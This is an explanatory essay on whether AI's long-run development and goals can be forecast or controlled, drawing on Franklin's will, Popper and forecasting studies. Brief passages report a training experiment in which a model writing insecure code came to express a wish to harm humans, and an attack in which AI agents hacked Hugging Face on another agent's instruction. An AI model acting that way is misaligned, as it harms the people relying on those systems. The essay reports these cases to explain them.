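# Can the Long-Term Development of AI and the Goals It Preserves Be Predicted and Controlled?

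## The question and the ideas it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks for which people use their minds, such as translating a text, proving a theorem or planning a project. Debate about its long-run development concerns whether anyone can foresee what AI will become over decades, centuries or longer, and whether anyone can decide which goals it will then serve. Human institutions are a discouraging comparison, because successors neglect or reinterpret their founders' charters and wills, or find that the conditions those documents assumed no longer hold. Software differs in a way that might matter a great deal, because a computer can copy a program exactly, and anyone who keeps the copy and a machine to run it on can start it again unchanged a century later.

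Benjamin Franklin's will makes the human side of this contrast easy to measure, because he wrote down both a purpose and a forecast. In the *Codicil to his Will* of 1789, he left a thousand pounds each to Boston and Philadelphia. Managers in each city were to lend the money at five per cent to married craftsmen under twenty-five who had served an apprenticeship, then lend the repayments out again. Franklin expected each fund to reach £131,000 after a hundred years. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works, and he expected the rest to grow to £4,061,000 over the next hundred years. He hoped that no part of the money would "be diverted to other purposes", but he also wondered whether the scheme was a "vain fancy".

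Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, found that the managers of Franklin's funds in Boston and Philadelphia failed to keep lending to individuals, and that the two funds together held $6.5 million in 1991, against a forecast of $36 million. Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?* attributes part of the shortfall to the demise of the apprenticeship system in which Franklin had grown up. In Boston it even became unclear who the managers were. The codicil to Franklin's will named the town's selectmen, and by the 1890s a board of aldermen claimed to be their successors. Swett, in *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, recounts that the state's highest court ruled in 1903 that the aldermen had no powers over the fund. Boston's first-century money did go into a technical school, which fits the clause on public works well enough.

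An AI company can do something Franklin could not. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, meaning the numbers that make up the model, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* cited the cost and complexity of keeping old models open to the public. The weights can last indefinitely if somebody stores them, but running the model also requires somebody who wants to run it and will pay for the machines. Anthropic's promise covers only storage, and it depends on the company's survival.

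### What a model is and where its goals come from

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. A language model takes text as input and outputs a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Developers set the weights by training the model. In the first phase, pre-training, they run the model on existing text, check how much probability it gave to the word that actually followed, and adjust the weights slightly to raise that probability. They repeat this an enormous number of times. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes this as lowering the average surprise of human writing, where the surprise of a text x is −log s(x) and s(x) is the probability the model gives to x. In post-training, developers have the model respond to requests, score the responses, and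 adjust the weights to make the better kinds of response more likely.

Nobody enters goals into an AI system directly, but the finished system behaves as if it had them. A workable definition therefore has to be based on behaviour: a goal is an outcome that a system's choices systematically promote, whether or not anything inside the system explicitly represents it. Levine warns that the score used in training often does not become the system's goal, especially when conditions in use differ from those in training. Levine also says a theory that could predict a system's goals from how developers trained it would be an important advance.

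Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer a partial account of what happens instead. In pre-training, a model learns to continue the speech of many characters, real and fictional. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users meet. Some of their evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and it also began to express a desire to harm humans. When the researchers changed the requests to ask explicitly for insecure code, this side effect did not appear, although the code in the training data was the same. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by the sort of character each reply suggests. Somebody who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious, while somebody who supplies them on request is merely following instructions.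 They are unsure how complete their account is, but the experimental result doesn't depend on it, and that result is a problem for anyone who hopes to set a model's goals by choosing its training data. Anthropic acknowledges that "even those of us shaping it don't fully know" who its own assistant is.

Alignment is the match between the goals a system pursues and the goals its makers or users intended. Developers may publish their intentions in a document such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a formal framework for how the company's models should behave. After writing such a document, a developer still has to get its models to conform to it.

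An agent is a system that acts in pursuit of a goal, and agency comes in degrees. Levine's scale runs from a thermostat, through a chess engine that plans many moves ahead, to a human who chooses goals, revises them and pursues them for decades. In current AI, "agent" usually means a model that uses tools such as a web browser over many steps without a person approving each one.

Such an agent can get a goal in two ways. The first is through an instruction, which is text in the model's input. An instruction doesn't change the weights, and the goal normally disappears when the text is removed. The earliest chat assistants relied largely on such text. Developers placed sample conversations before each request (fourteen in one case that Marks and colleagues describe), and the model continued in the same helpful manner. Instructions can also come from other AI agents. In the July 2026 attack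 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hundreds of agents adopted the goal of hacking the site, and Levine notes that another AI agent had supplied it. The second way is through training, which can form a disposition in the weights. Every copy of the model then has that disposition, whatever the user types.

Dispositions are more durable than instructions, but more training can remove them. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AI made its behaviour worse in situations close to those documents, and that the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. An exact copy therefore preserves a disposition only until somebody trains the copy further, which developers routinely do.

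Most claims about the far future concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. No existing system meets this standard. The cost condition matters because it would let an institution hand all of its work to machines. Franklin's plan, by contrast, presumed that every generation in Boston would produce "virtuous and benevolent citizens" willing to run the fund without pay.

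### Four questions that people run together

Somebody who asks whether AI can be predicted and controlled may have any of these in mind:

- Can anyone forecast AI capabilities, meaning what systems will be able to do and when?
- Can governments, companies or anyone else steer the development of those capabilities?
- Will a given system's goals persist through learning, copying and replacement by successors?
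- Can anyone foresee the world that such systems produce?

An answer to one of these questions settles little about the others. For example, people may be able to forecast AI development without being able to steer it. A common measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) at which a system still succeeds about half the time. According to Levine, AI systems had a time horizon of only seconds on a set of software tasks in 2019, and one of about sixteen hours by May 2026. The horizon doubled about once every seven months, and lately the doublings have come sooner. A forecaster can extrapolate that trend without having any power to change it. Competition could make this situation normal. Levine describes firms and states handing decisions to technology they do not understand because those that hold back lose to those that don't. If so, every participant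 might foresee the result, but none could prevent it alone.

An AI system can also keep its goal without making the future foreseeable. Levine imagines a delivery drone whose map marks a highway as the destination. The drone has exactly the goal its owner intended, but it still delivers the pizza into traffic. Another example is a goal that Finnveden and colleagues think AGI could preserve, that civilisation should go on making its decisions democratically. A system might keep that goal for a million years, but nobody could predict at the start what the voters would choose.

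Steering AI development may work at first but have no lasting effect. Forethought, a research organisation, thinks that deciding what character AI systems should have is among the most valuable work available today. It sees the main counterargument as the possibility that competitive pressure will undo the effects of those decisions.

### Prediction without control, and control without prediction

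Predicting something means saying in advance what will happen, and controlling it means making a chosen outcome happen. Either is possible without the other. Astronomers can calculate the time of a solar eclipse centuries ahead but cannot change it. A thermostat can hold a room at 20°C all winter without a weather forecast, because it turns the heating on when the measured temperature falls below the setting and off when it rises above it. If an unexpected cold front arrives, the heating uses some extra fuel. The thermostat works by feedback control, which means repeatedly measuring the result and correcting it rather than following one plan fixed in advance.

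Franklin's scheme was close to the opposite, because it fixed the interest rate and the type of borrower for two centuries. It could work as intended only if his picture of the economy stayed roughly true. Such a plan depends on good forecasts much more than feedback does, which is a reason to doubt any quick argument that nobody can control AI because nobody can predict it.

Feedback doesn't require the designer of a controller to know tomorrow's weather, but it does require knowing what the controls do. Levine supposes that someone wires the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room cools, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets colder still. Feedback also requires good measurements, and the trend in AI is unfavourable here. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier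 Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers who rely on reading what a model writes may therefore catch fewer problems. Over very long periods, someone, or some system, must also still want the original result when the time comes to make the correction, so long-run control depends on goal persistence in whatever does the controlling.

### Five views of the long-run future

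How well people can predict and control the future over millions of years depends on what kind of process history is. Finnveden and colleagues set out five possible views of this. The table adds what each view would imply for an observer today and for people trying to shape the outcome.

| View of the long-run future | Predictable today? | Open to control by people today? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction: humanity almost certainly dies out within a million years | Yes, in that respect | No |
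| Evolution: competition drives intelligent life towards maximal reproductive fitness | Yes, in broad outline | No |
| Moral convergence: reflection reliably leads intelligent life to one higher goal | Yes, for someone who knows where reflection leads | No |
| Permanent openness: at no time can anyone predict the choices of the next thousand years | No | Only in the short run |
| Stability that depends on early events: many different arrangements could last for millions of years or more | Not yet, but perhaps later | Possibly |

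In the extinction, evolution and moral convergence scenarios, the future is basically settled already, so it can be predicted in principle but nothing important is left to control. In the evolution scenario, the world is foreseeable even though particular goals do not persist, because competition eliminates every goal that reduces its holder's number of offspring. Under permanent openness, people still make choices, but their successors can undo those choices, and nobody can predict whether they will.

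Finnveden and colleagues consider permanent openness unlikely. In one of their arguments, society has a fixed chance each year of entering an arrangement it will never leave. If that chance is 0.1 per cent (a figure chosen only for illustration), the probability of avoiding every such arrangement for n years is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 37 per cent for a thousand years and less than 0.005 per cent for ten thousand. A defender of openness has to reply that no arrangement is really permanent, or that the yearly chance shrinks fast enough that the cumulative risk never approaches certainty. Franklin's trusts, and institutions like them, lend some support to the first reply. Much of the dispute is about whether AGI would weaken that support.

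Finnveden and colleagues defend the view that the long-term future could be stable in a way that depends on early events. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They allow that the future may instead end in extinction, evolution towards fitness or moral convergence. They also concede that institutions free to pursue philosophy might all converge on similar behaviour, in which case only those that refused some inquiries could keep different values.

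On this view, prediction and control are possible at different times. Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. Before it, people can influence the far future but cannot foresee it. Afterwards, an observer could foresee much of the future, but most people could change very little of it. Even if the far future depends on early events, the people who live through them do not necessarily control it. The decisive event might be a war, or a training run that went as wrong as the one with the insecure code. To choose the outcome, someone would have to know beforehand which action leads to which lasting arrangement. A thermostat can work without forecasts because it corrects errors as they occur, but a permanent mistake cannot be corrected. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could be good to make an institution stable against everything except a few approved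 sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. That would keep some ability to correct mistakes but make the future less predictable.

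## Does the growth of knowledge make the future of AI unpredictable?

Finnveden and colleagues think permanent openness is unlikely, but the philosopher Karl Popper believed he had proved something close to it, namely that nobody can predict the future course of history. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked what he called historicism, the idea that social scientists can discover laws or trends of history and foretell the future from them. Marxism was a leading example. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in five steps:

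1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
4. Therefore no theory of history can make predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicism, which aims at such a theory, fails.

According to McDonough, Thomas Malthus predicted mass starvation from population growth and the farming methods of his time, but could not have known what people would later learn about producing food. Karl Marx's prediction itself added to what people knew. Capitalists could read his account of capitalism's weaknesses and change their practices to avoid a revolution.

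Popper immediately limited this conclusion. He accepted predictions of what would happen under certain conditions, such as an economist's estimate of what a particular tax cut would do. He also said that the argument applies to historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge influences them. The argument therefore matters for AI to the extent that AI's future depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. Much of it probably does, because AI development consists mostly of finding out how to do things, although the supply of chips, electricity and money also matters.

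### Can anyone predict future knowledge?

Popper thought it nearly obvious that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things that people will know later and do not know now, then nobody knows them now. But the definition does not show that there will be any such things, and it does not stop anyone from correctly predicting what later scientists will believe, since a correct prediction would count as present knowledge. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will miss some exam questions because nobody can know the answers they don't know.

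The slogan alone proves very little. Past experience makes it likely that people will keep discovering important things, as Mises Wire agrees, but logic doesn't guarantee it. Expecting them to do so is also a prediction about history, though a vague one.

Popper published a more formal argument in *The Open Universe* (1982). He credited its method to a personal communication from Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, in about 1950. The argument concerns a predictor, either a scientist or a calculating machine, that tries to predict its own future results. In a simplified version, a machine is given all the relevant laws and starts calculating at noon what it will print at one o'clock.

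- The machine's own state helps to determine the printout, so it needs a complete description of itself. Storing that description changes its state, and the description is then out of date.
- Even with a correct description, it has to work through the steps that it will take between noon and one o'clock. This calculation is itself among those steps, so in general the machine cannot finish it early.
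- The answer therefore arrives at one o'clock or later, when it is no longer a prediction.

Some machines can easily predict their own output, such as one instructed to print "hello" at one o'clock. But no method of self-prediction works for every machine, because someone could always build a machine that uses the method to predict its own output and then prints something else. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, accepted a modest form of the claim, that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty.

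McDonough traces Popper's confidence to indeterminism, the belief that the world is more like a cloud than a clock. The argument about self-prediction doesn't need that belief, since it applies even to a machine in which every event has a cause. Popper extended the argument from single predictors to groups. Understanding Society (2009) quotes him as saying that "no society can predict, scientifically, its own future states of knowledge".

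### Would an outside predictor escape the proof?

An outside predictor would avoid this problem, and such predictors exist for AI systems. A developer can put a question to a copy of a model before anyone puts it to the original. If the two run in exactly the same way, including any random numbers, the copy's answer will match the original's. Nobody can run a copy of a parliament in this way. However, the developer needs to have the inputs, and if a system will spend the next fifty years reading new science, its inputs will include discoveries that haven't been made yet.

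Nobody can forecast civilisation as a whole from outside it. Suppose an AI system worked out in detail what scientists would know in 2100 and told people. People would then know it decades early, and the forecast of when they would learn it would be wrong. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher (2012) similarly argues in *The problem of future knowledge* that human forecasters who could predict discoveries in detail could make them in advance.

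More computing power does not remove the limit either. Scientific American describes a theorem by the physicist David Wolpert that applies to any predicting device, however powerful, inside the universe it makes predictions about. The proof uses a variant of the liar's paradox, roughly the question of whether the device's own answer will be "no". The theorem rules out a device that answers every question correctly, but it gives no particular reason to think that a device would get "Will AI systems run most companies by 2060?" wrong.

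Popper offers a proof of a narrow conclusion and a much broader claim based on experience. The broader claim is the one that matters for AI, and I think most of the dispute about it is really about how detailed a forecast has to be.

### Masrani, Daniel and the comparison with climate

Vaden Masrani, then a graduate student in machine learning, brought the argument into debates about AI. In *A case against strong longtermism* (December 2020), Masrani criticised the view that effects on the very far future should dominate decisions today. Its supporters often cite work on the dangers of AI as an example of what it recommends. Max Daniel, of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, replied at length, and Masrani answered in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* (2021).

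Daniel's main reply was that the argument would also count against climate policy. The harm from climate change by 2100 depends on batteries, carbon capture and how people adapt, all of which depend on future knowledge, yet nobody concludes that governments should give up on climate policy. Daniel thought the two problems "differ in degree but not in kind", and asked why conditional predictions should be good enough for climate change but not for AI.

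Masrani disagreed, using Popper's distinction between laws and trends to argue that forecasts of advanced AI rest on trends alone. A law holds everywhere and always. Astronomers can use the law of gravitation to predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061, assuming nothing hits it on the way. Climate scientists rely on the greenhouse effect and on the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, which states that warmer air can hold more water vapour. A trend is only a run of past observations, and it can stop. For example, a child who grows a foot in the first year will not keep growing at that rate for life.

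Another reason Popper distrusted supposed laws of history is that history happens only once. Farnam Street quotes his example of a caterpillar. Someone who has watched only one, however carefully, cannot foresee that it will turn into a butterfly. AI development as a whole also happens only once, but some parts of it repeat. Developers have trained many models and found that error falls in a regular way as they use more computation. They call these patterns "scaling laws", but in Popper's terms they are trends that have held over the range tested so far.

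Masrani is right that AI forecasters have nothing like the Clausius–Clapeyron relation. But climate forecasting differs less from AI forecasting than he suggests, because physical laws can predict how much warming a given amount of emissions will cause but not how much people will emit. Masrani himself quotes a 2008 survey in which just 19 per cent of climate scientists thought that models did a good job of projecting sea levels fifty years ahead. Understanding Society's *Predicting, forecasting, and superforecasting* (2016) adds that even if the rise in sea level is predictable, the response is not, since a society might retreat from the coast or build enormous water defences. The climate forecasts that matter to people therefore rest partly on physical laws and partly on guesses about society. AI forecasts rely more on guesswork, but the difference seems to be one of degree.

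Popper's argument also permits conditional predictions based on trends. He objected to "absolute" trends, which historicists treat as if they depended on no conditions. A forecaster can name the conditions, predicting for example that the time horizon of AI systems will keep doubling as long as spending on chips and research keeps growing and no government intervenes. Others can then check whether those conditions still hold. Masrani accepts some extrapolation of this kind but objects to carrying it arbitrarily far.

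### Forecasting a capability without knowing the discovery

People can predict that a machine will be built without knowing how it will work. According to Mises Wire, some people predicted television early in the twentieth century without understanding how to make a television set. Rescher, who otherwise agrees with Popper about future science, says that there is "no inherent problem about predicting that a certain discovery will be made"; the difficulty is in predicting its content.

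The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, whom Masrani quotes, makes the strongest argument on the other side. If someone in the Stone Age predicted the invention of the wheel, they would have to describe a rim, spokes and a hub to explain the prediction, and by then they would have invented it. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict an invention that consists of a radically new concept.

This argument works for the wheel because describing a wheel is most of the work of inventing one. But AGI is defined by what the system can do and at what cost, not by how it works, so anyone can understand the prediction without being any closer to building the system. Similarly, the trend in time horizons that Levine reports continued from 2019 to 2026 while developers found new training methods, and someone could have extrapolated it without guessing any of them. Masrani lists the claim that AGI will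 arrive within fifty years among "completely nonsensical predictions", but Popper's argument doesn't support so strong a verdict.

It does support a warning about detail. Rescher points out that forecasts become safer as they become vaguer. We can be quite sure that a tree is 25 feet high, give or take five, and completely sure that it is between an inch and a hundred yards high. The forecast "AI systems will be more capable in 2050" is safe but not much use to a government. Vague forecasts can fail too. Rescher quotes Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate in physics, who thought it highly improbable that there was any appreciable subatomic energy to tap.

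The argument is much stronger against forecasts of the world after AGI, because that world would depend on what the new systems discovered. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about the Singularity, a supposed point beyond which machines far outthink people, on the border between what Popper called "technological prediction" and what he called "prophecy". One reason is that the Singularity is supposed to be both a product of human ingenuity and beyond human understanding. A forecaster might give a decent estimate of when such systems will arrive but be able to say almost nothing about the century after.

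### Do probabilities survive, and can they guide decisions?

Popper's proof concerns certainty, so it does not rule out giving an event a 60 per cent chance. Masrani objected to such probabilities on separate grounds, arguing that the set of possible futures is infinite and nobody has a principled way to spread probabilities over it. In the discussion of *A case against strong longtermism*, Daniel replied that this would also prevent a host from estimating how many guests will come to a party tomorrow. A housemate might walk in and shout any whole number, so the possible evenings are infinite too. The host ignores nearly all of these differences and estimates one number, as does someone forecasting the year in which transformative AI will arrive. Daniel conceded that the year may be much harder to estimate, perhaps prohibitively so, but how hard it is remains an empirical question, which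 a theorem about infinite sets cannot answer.

I find this convincing as far as it goes, but a probability can't describe a possibility that nobody has thought of. A forecaster who reserves 20 per cent for "something else" still doesn't know what to prepare for.

Masrani also asked people never to compare made-up probabilities with probabilities derived from data, as when someone compares a guess about the benefits of AI safety research with the measured benefits of a health charity. Another participant answered that traders use subjective probabilities all the time and do well with them. But traders soon find out when they are wrong, while someone who estimates a policy's effects on the year 3000 never will.

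Uncertain forecasts can still guide decisions when one option looks better across most of the plausible outcomes. A government that is unsure whether dangerous AI systems are five or twenty-five years away has reason to pay for testing in either case. Over centuries, choosing becomes harder because later discoveries might reverse the effects of what people do now. It is then unclear which option helps, and more careful calculation can't settle the question.

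### What if discovery slows or ends?

Popper's argument depends on knowledge continuing to grow. If a civilisation reached technological maturity, a hypothetical state in which it could do nearly everything the laws of nature allow, new inventions would no longer upset forecasts. A future that is unpredictable today might therefore become predictable later, much as Finnveden and colleagues suggest.

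The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that science does approach an end of this sort. He observed that early chemists made great discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray, while a thousand later chemists with elaborate equipment found nothing so interesting. Rescher rejects this picture because new concepts keep replacing the framework in which earlier scientists worked. He also argues that nobody could ever confirm that technology was complete, because that would require knowing everything that is possible, which we could learn only from a completed science. A long pause in discovery wouldn't prove that nothing was left to find, since investigators might have reached the limits of their own abilities. Nobody knows how much there is to learn, so we can't estimate what remains the way geologists use the size of the earth to estimate how much oil is left to find.

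This shows that a civilisation could not be certain of its maturity. It might still be mature, and its history would then be easier to predict even if no one could prove why. Ten thousand years of fruitless searching by very capable AI systems would be fairly good evidence of maturity. The reply to Popper has two other weaknesses. Maturity would come after the period in which AI systems might make discoveries fastest, so it doesn't help anyone making forecasts today. And the members of a civilisation with no inventions left to make could still change their minds about ethics or politics.

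### A fixed goal in a world that keeps learning

Popper's argument does not show that designers must fail if they try to build an AI system that keeps one goal permanently, whatever it learns. The argument applies to developments only to the extent that new knowledge influences them, and these designers are trying to prevent new knowledge from influencing the goal. If they succeed, an observer can predict that, as long as the safeguards work, the system will be promoting the same outcome in a thousand years, though not how it will do so. Similarly, a weak chess player facing a strong engine can predict that they will lose without knowing which moves the engine will make.

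New knowledge could still affect the goal indirectly. Someone might discover a way to defeat the safeguards, and the designers cannot list such discoveries beforehand. The goal may also have to cover things its designers had no concept of. Rescher notes that the ancients knew swords well but could not even wonder whether a sword conducts electricity, because they lacked the concepts.

The designers also have to choose the goal before anyone knows what objections will emerge from later inquiry. The more seriously they take Popper's claim about future knowledge, the less reason they have to fix a goal early, because the safeguards that keep it from being corrupted would also keep it from being corrected. Franklin's plan for loans to young craftsmen looked sensible in 1789, but an executor that could neither forget nor revise its terms would still be looking for apprentices today.

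## How well long-range forecasts have done

Popper's argument leaves room for forecasts that give probabilities, which anyone can check afterwards if the forecasters stated them clearly enough. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 prediction that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, which is easy to compare with the population figures. Many other old forecasts can't be scored because they are too vague or because nobody kept the data needed to check them.

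### How to score a probability

One outcome can't show whether a forecaster was right to give an event a 70 per cent chance, so researchers score many forecasts and take the average. The usual rule is the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

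Under this rule, where lower scores are better, exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70 per cent chance. If they say 70 per cent, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they say 90 per cent, it rises to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

A good score takes two skills. Calibration means that events happen about as often as forecast, so those given a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Suppose that twenty countries might build nuclear weapons and two of them do. A cautious forecaster who gives every country 10 per cent is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09. A better-informed forecaster gives 50 per cent to four countries, including the two that go ahead, and zero to the other sixteen. This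 forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.05, by discriminating between the likelier countries and the rest.

A forecaster can also discriminate well with terrible calibration. One who gave a probability of zero to the two countries that built weapons and 100 per cent to the other eighteen would get the worst possible score, 1. But anyone who noticed the pattern could reverse the forecasts and get a perfect score. Forecasters can often correct poor calibration by studying their past results, but they usually need new information to discriminate better.

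### Tetlock's forecasts of bombs and borders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covered political forecasts of one to five years. Specialists struggled to beat people from other fields, and on matters such as changes of leader they struggled to beat a simple extrapolation from past frequencies. Tetlock had also asked some participants about events up to twenty-five years ahead, though he had little hope of finding any skill. The last of those forecasts came due in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored them.

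Thirteen people in 1988 and a second group of 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within five, ten and twenty-five years. The 1997 group also judged forty possible secessions and border changes. Participants spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and his co-authors chose slow-moving variables to give long-range forecasters a "sporting chance".

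They compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other gives every case a probability of change equal to the base rate, the share of cases that changed over the period. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the second rule is harder to beat than it looks. The table gives the average Brier scores.

| Question and distance | Share that changed | Always "no change" | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
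|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear experts clearly beat both rules at ten and twenty-five years. Their advantage over non-experts was almost entirely in discrimination, the ability to separate cases where an event will happen from cases where it won't. Over twenty-five years, they gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the countries that went nuclear and 9 per cent to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52 and 13 per cent. On borders, everyone beat the simple rules, but the specialists did no better than the non-specialists.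 Tetlock and colleagues think a plausible reason is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas political scientists have no comparable principles for predicting when a border will move.

Errors grew with the length of the forecast, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Part of this growth occurs because more countries change in twenty-five years than in five, so there is more to get wrong. Comparing the forecasters with the base-rate rule allows for this. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third lower than the rule's at five and ten years but only about an eighth lower at twenty-five. The nuclear experts' error was two-thirds lower than the rule's at ten years and half lower at twenty-five. Forecasters therefore still had some skill at twenty-five years, but much less on borders, which don't depend on engineering as nuclear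 weapons do.

Tetlock and his co-authors also extended the error curves beyond the data. Soon after fifty years, the border forecasts would be no better than always saying 50 per cent, while the nuclear experts would still do better than that after a hundred. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because each curve is based on three distances and always saying 50 per cent is easy to beat when change is rare. Always predicting "no change" does better as long as fewer than a quarter of the cases change.

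The main result also rests on very few events. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became nuclear powers in the period, and two of them count twice because both groups judged them. Tetlock and his co-authors attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

Forecasts of nuclear war made in 1997 show how much a good record can owe to luck. Proliferation experts gave an average chance of 5 per cent to the use of a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and non-experts gave 13 per cent. No one used one, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with 0.85 against the non-experts' 0.73. Because history runs only once, nobody can tell from the result whether the true risk was 5 per cent a year or practically zero. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe have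 the same problem, since people who give it a low probability will look better every year until it happens, if it ever does.

### The record on AI

AI capabilities can change quickly, but for decades leading researchers expected too much of them. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), an anonymous website, lists Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The site lists only forecasts that failed or are still open, so it can't show how common such mistakes were.

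Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 contest with 169 participants, including specialists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests). On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups did about equally well overall, but both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, language models did much better than participants expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters gave the AI outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent and specialists gave them 24.6 per cent, according to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki.

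In the same summary, the specialists' median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 is 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' is 0.38 per cent. The two groups' equal scores on three-year questions don't help much in deciding which to believe. The specialists forecast AI benchmark results more accurately, which counts slightly in their favour, but predicting that models will soon pass a maths test is very different from knowing what will happen after they can do everything.

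Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked a year and a half of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected what those leaders promised in six months to take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. The table shows some of the misses.

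| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
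| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| First solution by AI of a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher, surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, with hundreds of other important problems solved by October |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was more optimistic than most, but still too low. He expected models to score 97 per cent only in 2030, and they got close more than three years early. Forecasters underestimated AI's economic effects less consistently than its capabilities. Most correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd's estimate of AI revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out too high.

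These misses are also less independent than they look in a table. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is sensible when both seem about equally likely. But if the faster trend continues, every forecast made this way will be too low, whether it is about maths, programming or revenue, so five such misses should count as closer to one surprise than to five separate ones.

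Even professional AI forecasters can change their estimates by more than a year within three months. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, regularly updates its forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made only slight changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and felt somewhat more confident.

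Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent. They now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before this, the most bullish of them had thought it only as likely as not to arrive before 2029. They looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

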